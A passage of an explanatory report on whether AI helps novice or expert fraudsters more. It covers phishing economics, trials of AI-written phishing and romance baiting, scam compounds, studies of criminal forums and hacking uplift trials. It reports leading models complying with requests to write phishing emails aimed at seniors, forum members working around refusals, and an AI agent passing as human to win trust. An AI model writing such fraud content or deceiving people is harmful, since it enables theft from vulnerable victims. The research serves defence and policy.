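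In an invented case, fraudsters can steal a total of $10 million a year, and taking part costs each of them $20,000, including forgone wages. The $10 million is enough for 500 fraudsters to cover their costs. If AI halves the cost, 1,000 can do so, each stealing $10,000 instead of $20,000. The number of offenders doubles, but victims lose no more in total.

Herley and Florêncio think the real outcome is worse for the fraudsters, because they also use up the money they compete for. Nobody else can steal a dollar that has already gone, and a victim who has lost some money tends to guard the rest. They borrow a model from the economics of fishing grounds, where boats with open access catch fish faster than the stock recovers. If X is the money that phishers could steal and E is their total effort, then X changes at the rate

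dX/dt = f(X) − m × H(X, E)

Here f(X) is the rate at which new money becomes available, H is what phishers take, and m, which is at least 1, is how much money leaves the pool for each dollar stolen. In a steady state f(X) equals mH, so phishers take f(X)/m. Extra effort raises this amount at first, but beyond some point it shrinks the pool so much that total takings fall.

To include this effect in the invented case, suppose each fraudster takes $40,000 a year, minus $40 for every active fraudster. People join until their takings equal their cost.

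| Yearly cost of taking part | Number of fraudsters | Takings of each | Victims' total losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 250 | $30,000 | $7.5 million |
| $20,000 | 500 | $20,000 | $10 million |
| $10,000 | 750 | $10,000 | $7.5 million |

A fall in the cost of phishing from $30,000 to $20,000 raises victims' losses by a third, and a further fall to $10,000 brings them back down. The effect of cheaper phishing therefore depends on how many phishers there already are. Herley and Florêncio believed phishing had passed the point where losses peak. They cited an estimate that 66 per cent of the population had already received phishing emails, which left no large group for newcomers to exploit.

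AI may weaken that argument. It can write fluently in languages fraudsters do not speak and tailor messages to people who would ignore generic ones. If this adds enough new victims, losses will rise along with the number of fraudsters.

Herley and Florêncio also estimated what phishers earned. Measurements suggested that about 0.37 per cent of web users typed a password into a phishing site each year. They assumed that half of these people had their accounts compromised and that each lost $200, the median loss in a survey. For 165 million American users, that comes to about $61 million a year, roughly a fiftieth of a widely quoted estimate. Divided among the 113,000 participants other researchers had counted in one underground market, it would be about $540 each. Herley and Florêncio warned that the total could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

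These figures are old, and they are averages. The first people to adopt a cheaper method earn more until others catch up. Unusually skilled fraudsters can also keep earning more, because competition removes profit only for the people who were barely willing to join. Cheaper phishing changes who those people are, because it draws in people with poorly paid alternatives, who push out people who could earn more elsewhere. As Herley told Dark Reading in *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job*, more automation means a lower barrier to entry and a lower return.

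Experienced fraudsters can also profit from newcomers by selling to them. Herley and Florêncio suggest that people who have found phishing disappointing can earn more by renting out servers and spam networks to beginners who still believe the stories of easy money. If AI attracts many such beginners, some of the benefit may go to their suppliers.

### Which replies are worth answering

A phishing email costs almost nothing to send, but many frauds become expensive as soon as somebody replies. In the "Nigerian" scam, a stranger offers a share of a fortune and then asks for money to release it. Every reply starts a long correspondence, and most people who reply eventually back out. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, treats this as a problem of sorting real victims from people who will waste the scammer's time. A reply is worth pursuing when

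share of real victims among repliers × gain from a victim > cost of pursuing a reply

If a scammer takes $2,000 from each victim and spends $20 pursuing each reply, at least 1 per cent of the people who reply must become victims for the scam to break even. If a chatbot does the writing and the cost falls to $0.20 per reply, the scam breaks even at 0.01 per cent.

The rule explains why scammers name Nigeria even though many people associate the country with this scam. In one online catalogue of these emails, 51 per cent named Nigeria as the source of the money. Herley argues that an absurd story helps the scammer because sceptics delete it before the scammer spends anything on them, so mostly gullible people reply. But a scammer who can pursue replies for pennies has less need to put sceptics off, and can send a believable story instead.

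In one of Herley's examples, one person in 100 is a potential victim, and a success gains a scammer nine times what a failure costs. The scammer can rank people by how promising they look, and ranks a random potential victim above a random other person 90 per cent of the time. The scammer profits most by pursuing only the best prospects, who include 34 per cent of potential victims and 1.3 per cent of everyone else. If the cost of pursuit falls to an eleventh, then by the same formula the scammer profits most by pursuing about 82 per cent of potential victims and 18 per cent of everyone else. There are then 2.4 times as many victims, although the scammer has become no better at choosing people or persuading them.

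Lower costs also keep beginners from running out of money before their first success, which is not a problem for rich gangs. Suppose an attempt costs $20 and one in a thousand succeeds. Herley calculates that a scammer with $10,000 has about a 60 per cent chance of spending it all without finding a victim. At $0.20 an attempt, the same budget pays for 50,000 attempts, which should yield about 50 victims.

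Established gangs keep two advantages: experience and the ability to cash out. Learning to recognise a promising target may take hundreds of victims, and competing criminals have little reason to share what they know. Emptying bank accounts with stolen passwords also requires recruiting and managing money mules, people who pass stolen funds through their own accounts. If the bank can stop or reverse the transfer, the scammer gains nothing from the attack.

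A beginner can buy help with cash-out. If the helpers keep half of the $2,000, the share of targets who must be real victims for the beginner to break even doubles, from 1 to 2 per cent at the old cost of pursuing each target and from 0.01 to 0.02 per cent at the new one. The lower cost therefore lets a beginner break even on a small cut of the proceeds. It does not increase the supply of money mules, though, and if mules are scarce they can charge more as the number of fraudsters grows.

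### Phishing emails by AI and by experts

The best-known experiment on AI phishing found that AI could match human experts. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly assigned them to four groups. The first group received an ordinary scam email, and the second an email written by human experts. The third received emails from an AI system that researched each person online and wrote to them individually. The fourth received emails from the same system after a person had checked them and corrected them where necessary. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same click rates.

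A much larger trial had a different result. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) emailed about 7,700 people as part of a university's security training. Some recipients got a generic email written by a person or by AI. Others got a personalised email written by an automated AI system, and 100 got one written by a senior researcher with expertise in phishing.

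| Share of recipients who clicked | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic email by a person | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic email by AI | Not tested | 3.7% |
| Personalised email by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Personalised email by AI, checked by a person | 56% | Not tested |
| Email by a human expert | 54% | 24.2% |

The overall rates are probably lower in the second trial because its recipients had just received training material and instructions to delete anything suspicious. The difference between the AI and the experts is harder to explain. Heiding and colleagues' experts wrote one email for their whole group, about a research project that might interest people in many fields, while the AI wrote a separate email for each person. In Czybik and colleagues' trial, the expert and the AI both tailored their emails, using the same information about each recipient. The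 expert spent seven minutes on each recipient and did much better than the AI.

The second trial also used weaker AI than it needed to. Czybik and colleagues ran fairly small open-weight models on their own hardware, as a secretive attacker might, whereas Heiding and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which were among the best models of 2024. Current models would probably come closer to the expert's result, which is itself imprecise because it is based on 24 clicks.

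Even so, the AI system cost less than $0.03 an email, and its 3,310 emails produced 330 clicks. Getting that many clicks would take the expert about 160 hours at the expert's click rate and pace. The AI system is therefore the better choice for an expert who wants as many passwords as possible, though writing by hand is still better for getting one particular person's password.

A beginner with the same system would get the same 330 clicks. Someone who could previously only copy a generic template would raise their click rate from about 4 per cent to 10 per cent, while an expert who switched to AI would get a lower click rate but send more emails. AI would therefore narrow the gap in email quality between beginners and experts, although neither trial directly compared the two using AI. The closest evidence on whether skill still helps comes from a group that received AI emails checked by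 a person. They clicked slightly more often than the group that received unchecked AI emails, but the difference was less than one person in a group of 25.

Czybik and colleagues call the technical effort of setting up such a system moderate, which may still be too much for someone who has never written a program. The system also does not improve steadily with more information. The people it found the most public information about clicked only 6.3 per cent of the time, half as often as those it found little about. Emails based on long profiles were vaguer and less accurate. An experienced fraudster might notice this and give the system less information.

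Heiding and colleagues also estimated the value of the clicks. They assumed that 2.35 per cent of clicks lead to a successful phish, a rate taken from ordinary online marketing, and that each success brings in $136. To compare phishing with a normal job, they subtracted the average American wage of $34.55 an hour. On that basis, emails by experts lost $31 an hour, fully automated emails made $66, and AI emails with human checking made $7. Checking took more time than the extra clicks were worth, so in this model human skill lowers profits when AI is used, although it raises them otherwise.

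The model leaves out the work of turning a click into money. On their figures, an automated campaign finds one paying victim in about 79 emails. About $87 of the $136 is left after the cost of those emails, including a minute of work on each at the average American wage. If cashing out takes more than two and a half hours per victim, an American on that wage would do better in a legal job. At $5.47 an hour, the Russian wage they also considered, the limit is nearly 23 hours. Slow cash-out would therefore drive out people with good legal alternatives long before people without them, much as Herley and Florêncio would expect.

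Older people are a common target of fraud, and some of the same researchers have tested AI emails on them. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two organisations for seniors in California. Twelve people, or 11 per cent, clicked on a link. The trial shows that AI emails can work on this group, but not how much AI adds, because nobody received a human-written email for comparison. The researchers also asked six leading models to write such emails. Four complied at least 70 per cent of the time with at least one simple way of putting the request, which shows that refusal is a weak barrier to beginners. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 complied least often.

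### When the fraud is a conversation

Unlike a scam email, which has to succeed only once, a romance scam goes on for weeks. In romance baiting, a fraudster befriends or courts someone online and then steers them into a fake investment, usually in cryptocurrency. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could do the befriending. They asked 22 volunteers to text with two new acquaintances for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The volunteers did not know that one was a person and the other an AI agent.

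On the seventh day, both acquaintances asked each volunteer to install a harmless app. About 46 per cent (roughly ten volunteers) did so for the AI, and 18 per cent (roughly four) for the person. The volunteers reported trusting the AI more and sent it most of their messages. One described it as a very good listener. Some briefly suspected they were talking to a machine, but nearly all of them accepted a simple excuse.

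The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, who took part during their working day. Real scammers have had months of practice, as Gressel and colleagues point out, so the trial compares AI with beginners rather than experts. The AI and the human partners also recommended different apps for different reasons, which may explain some of the gap. Installing a free app is also a much smaller commitment than handing over one's savings.

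*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing comparison with experts, though for political persuasion and fundraising. In the first three experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation that typically lasted about 14 minutes. The persuader was either AI or a human, and the humans included ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers, and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

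| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they achieved, in points | AI's lead over them, in points | AI's effect as a multiple of theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 | 1.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 | 1.6 |

Poor persuaders therefore gain the most from handing the conversation over to AI, in both absolute and proportional terms, as in customer support. But here the gap between poor and good persuaders almost disappears, because the AI does all the talking. None of the human persuaders worked with AI during the conversations, so an expert who told the AI what to say might still do better than a beginner who left it alone.

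Experts learned surprisingly little from the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be chance.

The AI owed much of its lead to speed. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at a human pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. This limits what the result implies for romance scams, since an agent that pretends to be human cannot send 300 words in a second. Gressel and colleagues' agent wrote short messages with pauses and typing errors and still beat its human rivals. Both findings make sense if AI at human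 speed is about as persuasive as a skilled person and much more persuasive than a barely trained one. Using AI would then be a large improvement for a fraudster who is bad at conversation.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could persuade people to give money, which might be harder than changing their opinions. After a conversation with AI or a professional fundraiser, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the fundraisers raised donations by an average of 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The amounts were tiny and the charity was real, but fraudsters would benefit from two other findings. The AI's success at changing opinions depended more on how many claims it made than on how many were accurate, and people were poor at noticing which claims were false.

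Five to ten months later, the AI's influence on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, the AI no longer affected donations. This decline hardly matters to a fraudster who is paid immediately. One who wants repeated payments has to keep the conversation going, but that takes little effort with AI.

### Scam compounds

Large crime syndicates run most romance baiting from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, where many of the workers are victims of trafficking. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, mostly trafficking survivors, and 30 had senior or specialist roles, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist.

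The syndicates divide the work by skill. Low-level workers find targets and build trust, using scripts and invented personalities that managers supply. These workers must hand the conversation to a senior specialist when a victim seems ready to invest. In a division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 per cent of the staff did the scripted chatting. The other 13 per cent extracted the money at the end, laundered it, and handled technology and management.

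These workers resemble the support staff in the Philippines, who also wrote to strangers in a second language with on-screen suggestions. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said ChatGPT was part of their daily work. Workers used it to polish their messages, draft replies from the chat history, and translate into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Italian. Translation lets the syndicate approach people it could not have approached before, so it may widen the pool of victims in a way that Herley and Florêncio's model does not allow for.

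The unskilled workers probably gain the most ability from AI, but many are captives with quotas to meet, and the proceeds go to the people who run the compound. A study would therefore find that AI helps novices most here if it measured individual performance, but probably that it helps experts most if it measured income. Counting offenders by skill is misleading in a business like this, because the novices work under the experts' control.

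How much more the syndicates could steal depends on how many senior specialists they can find. If AI took over all the scripted chatting and a syndicate retrained everyone for the remaining jobs, the same number of people could handle up to 7.7 times as many victims, since those jobs now occupy only 13 per cent of the staff. An increase that large is unlikely. Insiders said that syndicates trust only their most skilled people with the final stage, because one mistake can waste weeks of work. If such people are hard to find, automation will mostly save the syndicate the cost of housing and guarding its workers, and victims' losses will rise much less.

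Despite those savings, the syndicates had not yet fully automated their scams. Gressel and colleagues found trials in which one worker used AI to run several chats at once, and some automation of the first messages, but no scam that AI ran from start to finish. Insiders said the main reason was that trafficked labour was still cheaper than AI. That comparison will change as AI gets cheaper or as police raid more compounds. An operation that doesn't hold captives in a compound is harder to find, although fewer than 0.05 per cent of perpetrators are caught even now.

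A lone beginner could copy part of this. Ready-made fake investment sites are cheap, and the week-long trial suggests that an agent can befriend victims. Commercial moderation filters would have been little help. The three that Gressel and colleagues tested correctly identified none of 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations, because friendly chat looks innocent. But the beginner would still have to persuade the victim to invest and then launder the money, two jobs that the syndicates do not give to beginners. AI is therefore more likely to produce many small romance frauds by individuals than many one-person versions of a compound.

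North Korea's IT workers use false or borrowed identities to get remote jobs at foreign companies and, as in the compounds, the organisation behind them takes most of the money. AI can help a weak programmer get through an interview, write fluent English and do enough of the job to keep it. That could let the state use people it would once have had to train for longer, or let one good programmer hold several jobs. But an impostor working alone would still need convincing documents, an accomplice to receive the company's laptop and a way to collect the salary, all of which the state provides for its workers.

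Comparing the earnings of fraud groups that buy AI tools with those of groups that don't can't show whether the tools increased earnings, because a rich group can afford more tools of every kind and might have earned more anyway. A better test would compare early and late adopters over time, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did.

### Where the losses fall

The balance between novices and experts also depends on how much each group was stealing before AI. Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, according to FBI figures that Heiding and Lermen cite. The about 147,000 victims lost an average of $33,000 each, roughly 245 times the payoff that Heiding and colleagues assumed for a successful phishing email. Most victims probably lost far less, because a few very large losses can raise the average.

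Losses of that size are typical of long, organised frauds. Gressel and colleagues report that victims of romance baiting often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, and cite an estimate that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years. None of these figures is broken down by the offender's skill, so the shares taken by unskilled and expert offenders remain a guess.

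A single answer can also distort survey estimates of fraud. Herley and Florêncio describe a survey of 4,917 American adults that put the national cost of identity theft at $15.6 billion. The estimate would have been $27.9 billion if the researchers had not excluded one person's doubtful claim to have lost $485,000. The FBI adds up actual reports instead of scaling up a sample, so one false claim distorts its totals less, but those totals leave out losses that victims never report.

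Counts of attempts are even less informative about who is gaining. Heiding and colleagues note that phishing reports to the FBI rose from about 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023, but much of that period came before chatbots were in wide use. Herley and Florêncio would warn against reading such a rise as a sign of success, since phishers may also make more attempts when each one brings in less. To tell whether AI is mainly bringing in beginners or enriching established groups, investigators would need to know how much each offender takes. If beginners are joining in large numbers, the typical offender's takings should fall even as the number of attempts grows.

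## What members of cybercrime forums did with AI

Beginners and experienced offenders both post on hacking and fraud forums, so researchers can see what each group tries with AI, though the posts rarely show what anyone earns. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Jack Hughes, Ben Collier and Daniel Thomas searched CrimeBB, a Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They concluded that AI had done little to help unskilled people get started and mostly saved time for people who already had some skill.

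The title refers to two scenarios that mark the smallest and largest changes the researchers thought plausible. "Vibercrime", the smaller, is named after vibe coding, which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting AI write it, without paying much attention to the code. In this scenario, skilled offenders become somewhat more productive, though checking the AI's work uses up part of the gain. More beginners take up cybercrime and sell shoddy products they do not understand and cannot maintain. The business otherwise stays much the same.

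In the "stand-alone complex" scenario, a name from the science-fiction series *Ghost in the Shell*, someone packages a whole gang's work into software that AI agents largely run, and sells it on forums as a source of passive income. People would still have to maintain the software, and its owners would compete for the same infected computers, servers and customers. Vibercrime would mainly have an entry effect, with each newcomer doing little harm. A stand-alone complex would add a large output effect, because one owner could run operations that used to need a gang.

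### How the researchers read the forums

Hughes, Collier and Thomas first searched for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model", and kept the whole thread if any post matched. They found 97,895 such threads started between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025. This count overstates how much members talked about AI, since "model" and "prompt" have many other uses.

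A topic model, a program that groups texts with similar meanings, sorted the threads into 122 topics, 11 of them about AI. None of the 11 had more than 100 threads in any month. But on six boards devoted to AI, the program left 43.7 per cent of threads without a topic. The counts are therefore too low, and are more useful for following trends than for measuring how common a topic was.

They also used a small open-weight language model to find threads about vibe coding. It picked out 2,603, about 80 per cent of which were relevant, and gave each a more specific label. It labelled 106 as cases where AI had helped someone overcome a barrier and 244 as cases where AI had changed how someone worked. These threads would be the most useful for comparing novices and experts, but when the researchers read them, the specific labels were almost always wrong. The study therefore provides no reliable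 count of the beginners AI helped.

The researchers added 300 threads chosen at random and 300 spread across the topics, bringing the total to 3,203, and two of them coded every thread by hand. One also read more than 20,000 further discussions. Without the extra 600 threads, they would have been misled, because the language model had mostly selected long discussions of vibe coding and missed other uses that were far more common. The main findings are based on the judgement of two people who know these forums well, not on success rates.

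### Who got help with coding

Members mostly used chatbots in place of search engines and cheat sheets, for tasks such as looking up an error message or finding code to copy. One member had spent an hour trying ten scripts for listing emails before ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time. Many success stories came from lawful jobs and hobbies. Up to December 2025, Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of a member using AI to discover a new software flaw or make malware meaningfully better.

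Experienced members said that users need to understand a program to find the broken part and ask the AI to fix it. Senior programmers on GitHub seem to have the same advantage. Beginners on the forums had less use for AI-written code because they could get ready-made scripts, some free. When one member explained how to disguise malware with a chatbot's help, a more experienced member replied that if this was the future of malware, a threat analyst could finish the day's work in an hour.

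Much of this testimony comes from skilled people, who have a reason to believe that skill still matters. Their skill earns them respect on these forums and sometimes a living. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, quote a member who argued that good malware still takes advanced knowledge and then admitted to "probably trying to protect my job". Another, who had some experience, called AI a huge time saver and worried about what a beginner could do with it. Complaints from beginners are better evidence, and Hughes and colleagues (2026) found a great many of them.

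Dupont and colleagues studied a much smaller sample, but it included offenders who are mostly absent from CrimeBB. They used a security company's search tool to find discussions of malicious AI between January and July 2025, and kept 163 threads from 21 forums. About 45 per cent came from two forums that admit members only by invitation or after vetting. They rated the technical level of the conversation low in 40 per cent of threads, medium in 28 per cent and high in 32 per cent. They rated threads rather than people, so an expert answering a beginner's question could raise the whole thread's rating.

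Even among these more expert members, AI was still at the stage of "experimental curiosity", according to Dupont and colleagues. Members thought AI was more promising for scams than for malware. But when members of one vetted forum asked for a section on AI in March 2025, several said they already used it routinely, and the administrators created the section.

### "Dark AI" and refusals

Sellers offered beginners a shortcut called "dark AI", meaning chatbots advertised as free of restrictions and often as specially trained for crime. WormGPT and FraudGPT are the best-known examples. Forum members asked for free access and speculated at length about the future of hacking, but Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that these products helped beginners learn or write working tools. The apparent developers of one much-publicised product eventually conceded that it was only a chatbot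 without restrictions, and blamed the media for its reputation. Interest in dark AI has declined since early 2024.

Dupont and colleagues counted 27 such products in 50 threads, and only six came up more than twice. Members dismissed several as scams, or as ordinary chatbots resold under a new name. One member warned that the seller of an automated calling system could have built in a way to receive every password his customers stole. Herley and Florêncio suggested that disappointed phishers can earn more by selling to beginners. The same seems to apply to dark AI, where selling the products was probably the surest way to profit.

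People who could pay had access to more capable help. Programmers who claimed experience in legitimate companies offered to build custom AI systems, and one member offered $120 an hour for help finding and setting up a model. An unskilled person with money can hire the expertise they lack this way, and the skilled person they hire can earn money without attacking anyone.

Mainstream chatbots were better than dark AI but refused many criminal requests. From late 2024 onwards, members complained that ways around the refusals were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Open-weight models, which members could run themselves, were slower and less capable, and needed expensive hardware. Hughes and colleagues conclude that refusals are useful even though determined people get past them, because constantly looking for new workarounds makes it hard to build a large operation on the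 AI. This conclusion depends partly on open-weight models remaining less capable than mainstream ones. The researchers also could observe only the people who complained, not how many gave up.

Refusals probably hinder beginners most, because beginners are more likely to ask for a whole criminal tool. An experienced coder often needs only ordinary code, which a model has no reason to refuse. Heiding and Lermen got several leading models to write phishing emails without much trouble, but phishing emails are harder to recognise than malware because they look a lot like marketing.

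Fake nude images show more clearly what happens when making something no longer takes skill. In 2023 a forum member was selling them for $1 each, which suggests that many customers could not make them on their own. In early 2026 ordinary users of the social network X began making sexualised images of real people with its built-in AI, Grok, without needing skill or a seller. There were calls to ban the platform.

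### Where AI use spread

AI made the most difference in schemes that already relied on automation and earned very little per attempt. In one such scheme, members used AI to fill websites with text, pushed the sites up the search rankings and collected advertising money. Their income was falling because search engines had begun to answer questions with AI summaries and fewer people clicked through, so they produced even more pages. Others sold AI-written e-books. Small schemes like these often brought in only a few hundred dollars a week, and most still involved a lot of editing and copying by hand.

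Operators of social media bots used AI to make their accounts look more human. The hard part was running many accounts without the platforms noticing, which takes practice but not much programming. People who already ran bots therefore had an advantage over beginners who used the same AI. One member guessed that if 5,000 people copied a successful AI-generated influencer, 4,995 would fail.

Some members ran romance scams or posed as women to sell sexual chat and pictures. They used AI to write messages, clone voices and produce images, either to handle more victims at once or to be more convincing to a few. Members said that some potential victims now preferred to talk to something they knew was a chatbot, and that others had become suspicious of anything that seemed automated. One advised a colleague who worked with a real woman to advertise that she was real and charge more.

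The evidence from these forums is consistent with the expectation that AI would help criminals most with written fraud. It does not show that AI narrowed the skill gap between beginners and experts in this kind of fraud, because nobody measured what either group earned before and after adopting it.

### Why cheap technical help may bring in few newcomers

Beginners could buy technical help long before chatbots. In the 1980s, hackers mostly built their own tools. Later, people who understood little about the tools could run ones that others had written, but they needed so much help that sellers found it more profitable to provide everything as a service. In this model, called crime as a service, a customer can rent a network of infected computers or pay a "booter" to knock a website offline.

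AI helps beginners less if they can already rent tools from criminals. Suppose a beginner working alone almost never succeeds, but succeeds in 3 per cent of attempts with a rented tool and 2 per cent with a tool written using AI. AI is then a large improvement on working alone, but adds nothing for a beginner who can afford the rental. In that case, a trial that compares AI only with search engines would overstate how much AI helps beginners. AI could still help people who have no money or do not trust criminal sellers.

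Newcomers also join the forums for company. Criminologists who study social learning argue that people are more likely to offend when they spend time with offenders and come to expect more reward than punishment. Hughes and colleagues found that new members valued the friendships and shared identity of hacking as much as the knowledge. Members wrote long threads about dark AI partly to have fun together. They resented posts written by chatbots, and one said they came to the forum for human interaction. A chatbot can explain a technique, but it cannot vouch for a beginner or introduce them to a partner.

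However, these studies are least likely to include people who would rather learn from a chatbot than from other hackers, because those people have little reason to join a forum.

Even a beginner with working tools has to manage servers, accounts and customers, and then cash out. Hughes and colleagues think this administration matters more than coding. They found almost no discussion of AI agents doing this work and no market for AI services to run infected computers or handle cash-out.

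In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) studied at which stages of fraud people talk about AI. They collected nearly eight years of posts and comments, up to January 2026, from nine communities on Dread, a forum on the anonymous network Tor. They assigned each community to a stage and counted mentions of AI, including products such as ChatGPT and WormGPT.

| Stage of fraud | Posts and comments | Mentions of AI | Share |
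|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tools and skills | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Stolen cards and data | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Fraud techniques | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Forged identities | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Fraud against banks | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Laundering and cash-out | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

The last two stages have only eight mentions of AI between them. They are small, but at the average rate for all nine communities they would have had about 52. The first mention in the laundering community came in February 2025, more than two years after the release of ChatGPT. Posts there drew more replies than posts at any other stage, with a median of four. Sundriyal and colleagues suggest this is because each laundering problem is different and mistakes have serious consequences, though a small community may also be friendlier.

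In the same data, one person seldom covers a whole fraud. About 72 per cent of the 50,761 users posted about only one stage, and 89 were active in all of the last three stages and at least one earlier stage. A beginner who learns to hack with AI would still need to find people for the other stages. Sundriyal and colleagues cannot rule out that AI is merely taking longer to reach the later stages, or that people who launder money are careful about what they write in public.

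### When silence is hard to interpret

Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI gave forum members a real advantage, someone would be selling it or writing guides to it. That is reasonable for a tool anyone could use, but less convincing for a method that stops working once it is popular, since whoever finds one does better to keep quiet. The researchers themselves interpret a decline in threads about AI-written articles to mean that the method had started to work and people no longer needed to discuss it. The decline in dark AI looks more like failure because members said the products were poor. Where members said almost nothing, as with agents, it is hard to know which explanation is right.

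The CrimeBB sample mostly leaves out organised gangs, state hackers and private groups, which can hide a lot of AI use. Workers in the scam compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied, for example, used ChatGPT every day, but Hughes and colleagues could learn little about professional fraud from the forums they studied. Dupont and colleagues reached some communities that are more selective, but members there may also keep their best ideas to themselves, and an unknown number are security analysts posing as criminals.

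### The first half of 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to 10 July 2026, which brought the total to 175,290 threads, and read another 575 closely. From January, forum members took up vibe coding in large numbers, mostly with Anthropic's Claude. Many beginners complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it, and the researchers again concluded that it worked only for people who were already skilled. Refusals still frustrated members, who tried more elaborate ways to avoid them.

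Some members now complained that they had finished a project with AI but could not make money from it. Coding was evidently not their last obstacle. Everyone now seemed to be expected to use AI, with little extra profit for anyone, and some members took low-paid manual jobs to supplement their income from fraud. The vibercrime scenario's modest productivity gains had arrived, but there was little sign of its many new beginners. Agents had begun to take over some routine administration and bot activity, but this was far short of the "gang in a box" of the stand-alone complex scenario.

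That could change quickly. The data end before AI-assisted attacks began to rise in September 2026. Most of the threads are about chatbots and coding assistants, but agents have since solved hacking challenges in RAND trials.

The newcomers to cybercrime may already be skilled programmers. Since mid-2025 forum members have worried increasingly about losing programming work to AI, and in 2026 many reported lower prices and fewer freelance jobs. Hughes and colleagues think layoffs could push skilled developers into fraud and other cybercrime, and that this may be the most important way AI affects cybercrime. In Becker's terms, AI would lower w, the legal income a person gives up to offend, for people who already know how to program.

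## Hacking trials with chatbots and with agents

A randomised trial can measure how far people get without AI, which forum posts can't show. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, commissioned one from RAND to see how AI's benefit varies with skill. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave hacking exercises to 157 people, half of whom could use AI, between September 2025 and January 2026.

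### What chatbots did for novices in 2025

The AI group used chatbots, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The exercises were "capture the flag" challenges, in which players break into a practice system and prove it by retrieving a hidden piece of text. Three were attack chains, which take the player through a whole operation one question at a time. Participants had eight hours.

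On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. Novices who finished a challenge worked 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. Both results suggest that AI narrowed the skill gap, but they were generally not statistically significant.

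By a rough calculation, a trial of this size can settle little. If it had equal numbers of people at two skill levels, each of the four groups contained about 39 people. With completion rates near a half, the margin of error would be about 22 points on each skill level's gain and 31 points on the difference between the gains. The observed difference was 13 points. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that small would require around 1,900 people, or somewhat fewer if completion rates were far from a half.

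The speed figures are also limited because they cover only people who finished. If AI helped some slower people finish, those people lowered the AI group's average speed, and AI saved more time than the figures show.

Almost nobody in either group finished the harder chains, with or without AI, so those chains provide no evidence about which group gained more. A 2025 chatbot was evidently not enough to get either group through a difficult attack in a day.

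AI helped novices most on the first few questions of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, as opposed to "execution" uplift, which would help at every step. They think AI gave novices some mixture of basic skills and the motivation to carry on. Similarly, in the support study, new workers with the AI tool were less likely to quit.

However, help at the start adds little to the chance of finishing. Suppose an attack has five steps and a novice has a 40 per cent chance of getting through each. The chance of completing all five is 0.4⁵, or about 1 per cent. If AI raises the chance to 80 per cent for the first step only, the overall chance doubles to 2 per cent. If it raised the chance to 90 per cent for every step, the overall chance would be 59 per cent. Novices who get help only at the start will therefore mostly still fail, but later, although some may stay long enough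 to learn the rest.

Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40 per cent of those, or about one AI user in five, had to follow up at least three times. The trial measured the uplift from models with their safeguards on, so an attacker with an unrestricted model of the same ability might have gained more.

### A smaller trial with novices only

"Script kiddie" is hackers' slang for someone who runs attack tools without understanding them. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, Che, Poveda and colleagues designed eight simple attacks that such a person might try and divided each into small steps. Experts checked that the steps were feasible. The researchers then compared how far 38 novices got with AI-written code and with only the internet.

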